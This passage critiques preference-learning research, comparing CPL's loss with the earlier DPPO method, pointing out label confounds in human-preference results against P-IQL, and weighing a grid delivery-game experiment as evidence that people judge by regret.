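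Almost the same loss can also be derived without assuming that people judge by regret. DPPO, an earlier method, scores a segment by how close the policy's actions are to the recorded ones. CPL does nearly the same for the robot arms, where an action's log-probability is minus its squared distance from the policy's target. CPL's bias term also comes from DPPO, as does the preference predictor used with human answers. Comparing the two methods on those answers would have shown the effect of changing the loss alone, but the published table doesn't include DPPO.

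The human results are also confounded because CPL learned from the predictor's extra labels, while P-IQL fitted a reward function to the original answers. CPL's lead on three datasets could come from this difference in labels, from how CPL was trained, or from a better model of how people judge.

The delivery game gives stronger evidence that people judge by regret. Both learners used the same human answers, and a planner found the best policy for each learned reward function, so differences in reinforcement learning could not explain the result. The regret learner generally needed fewer answers, even though its reward fitting was slower and less stable. But the test used a small grid with a few known features, and nobody has shown the same effect on the robot tasks where CPL's simpler training is most useful.
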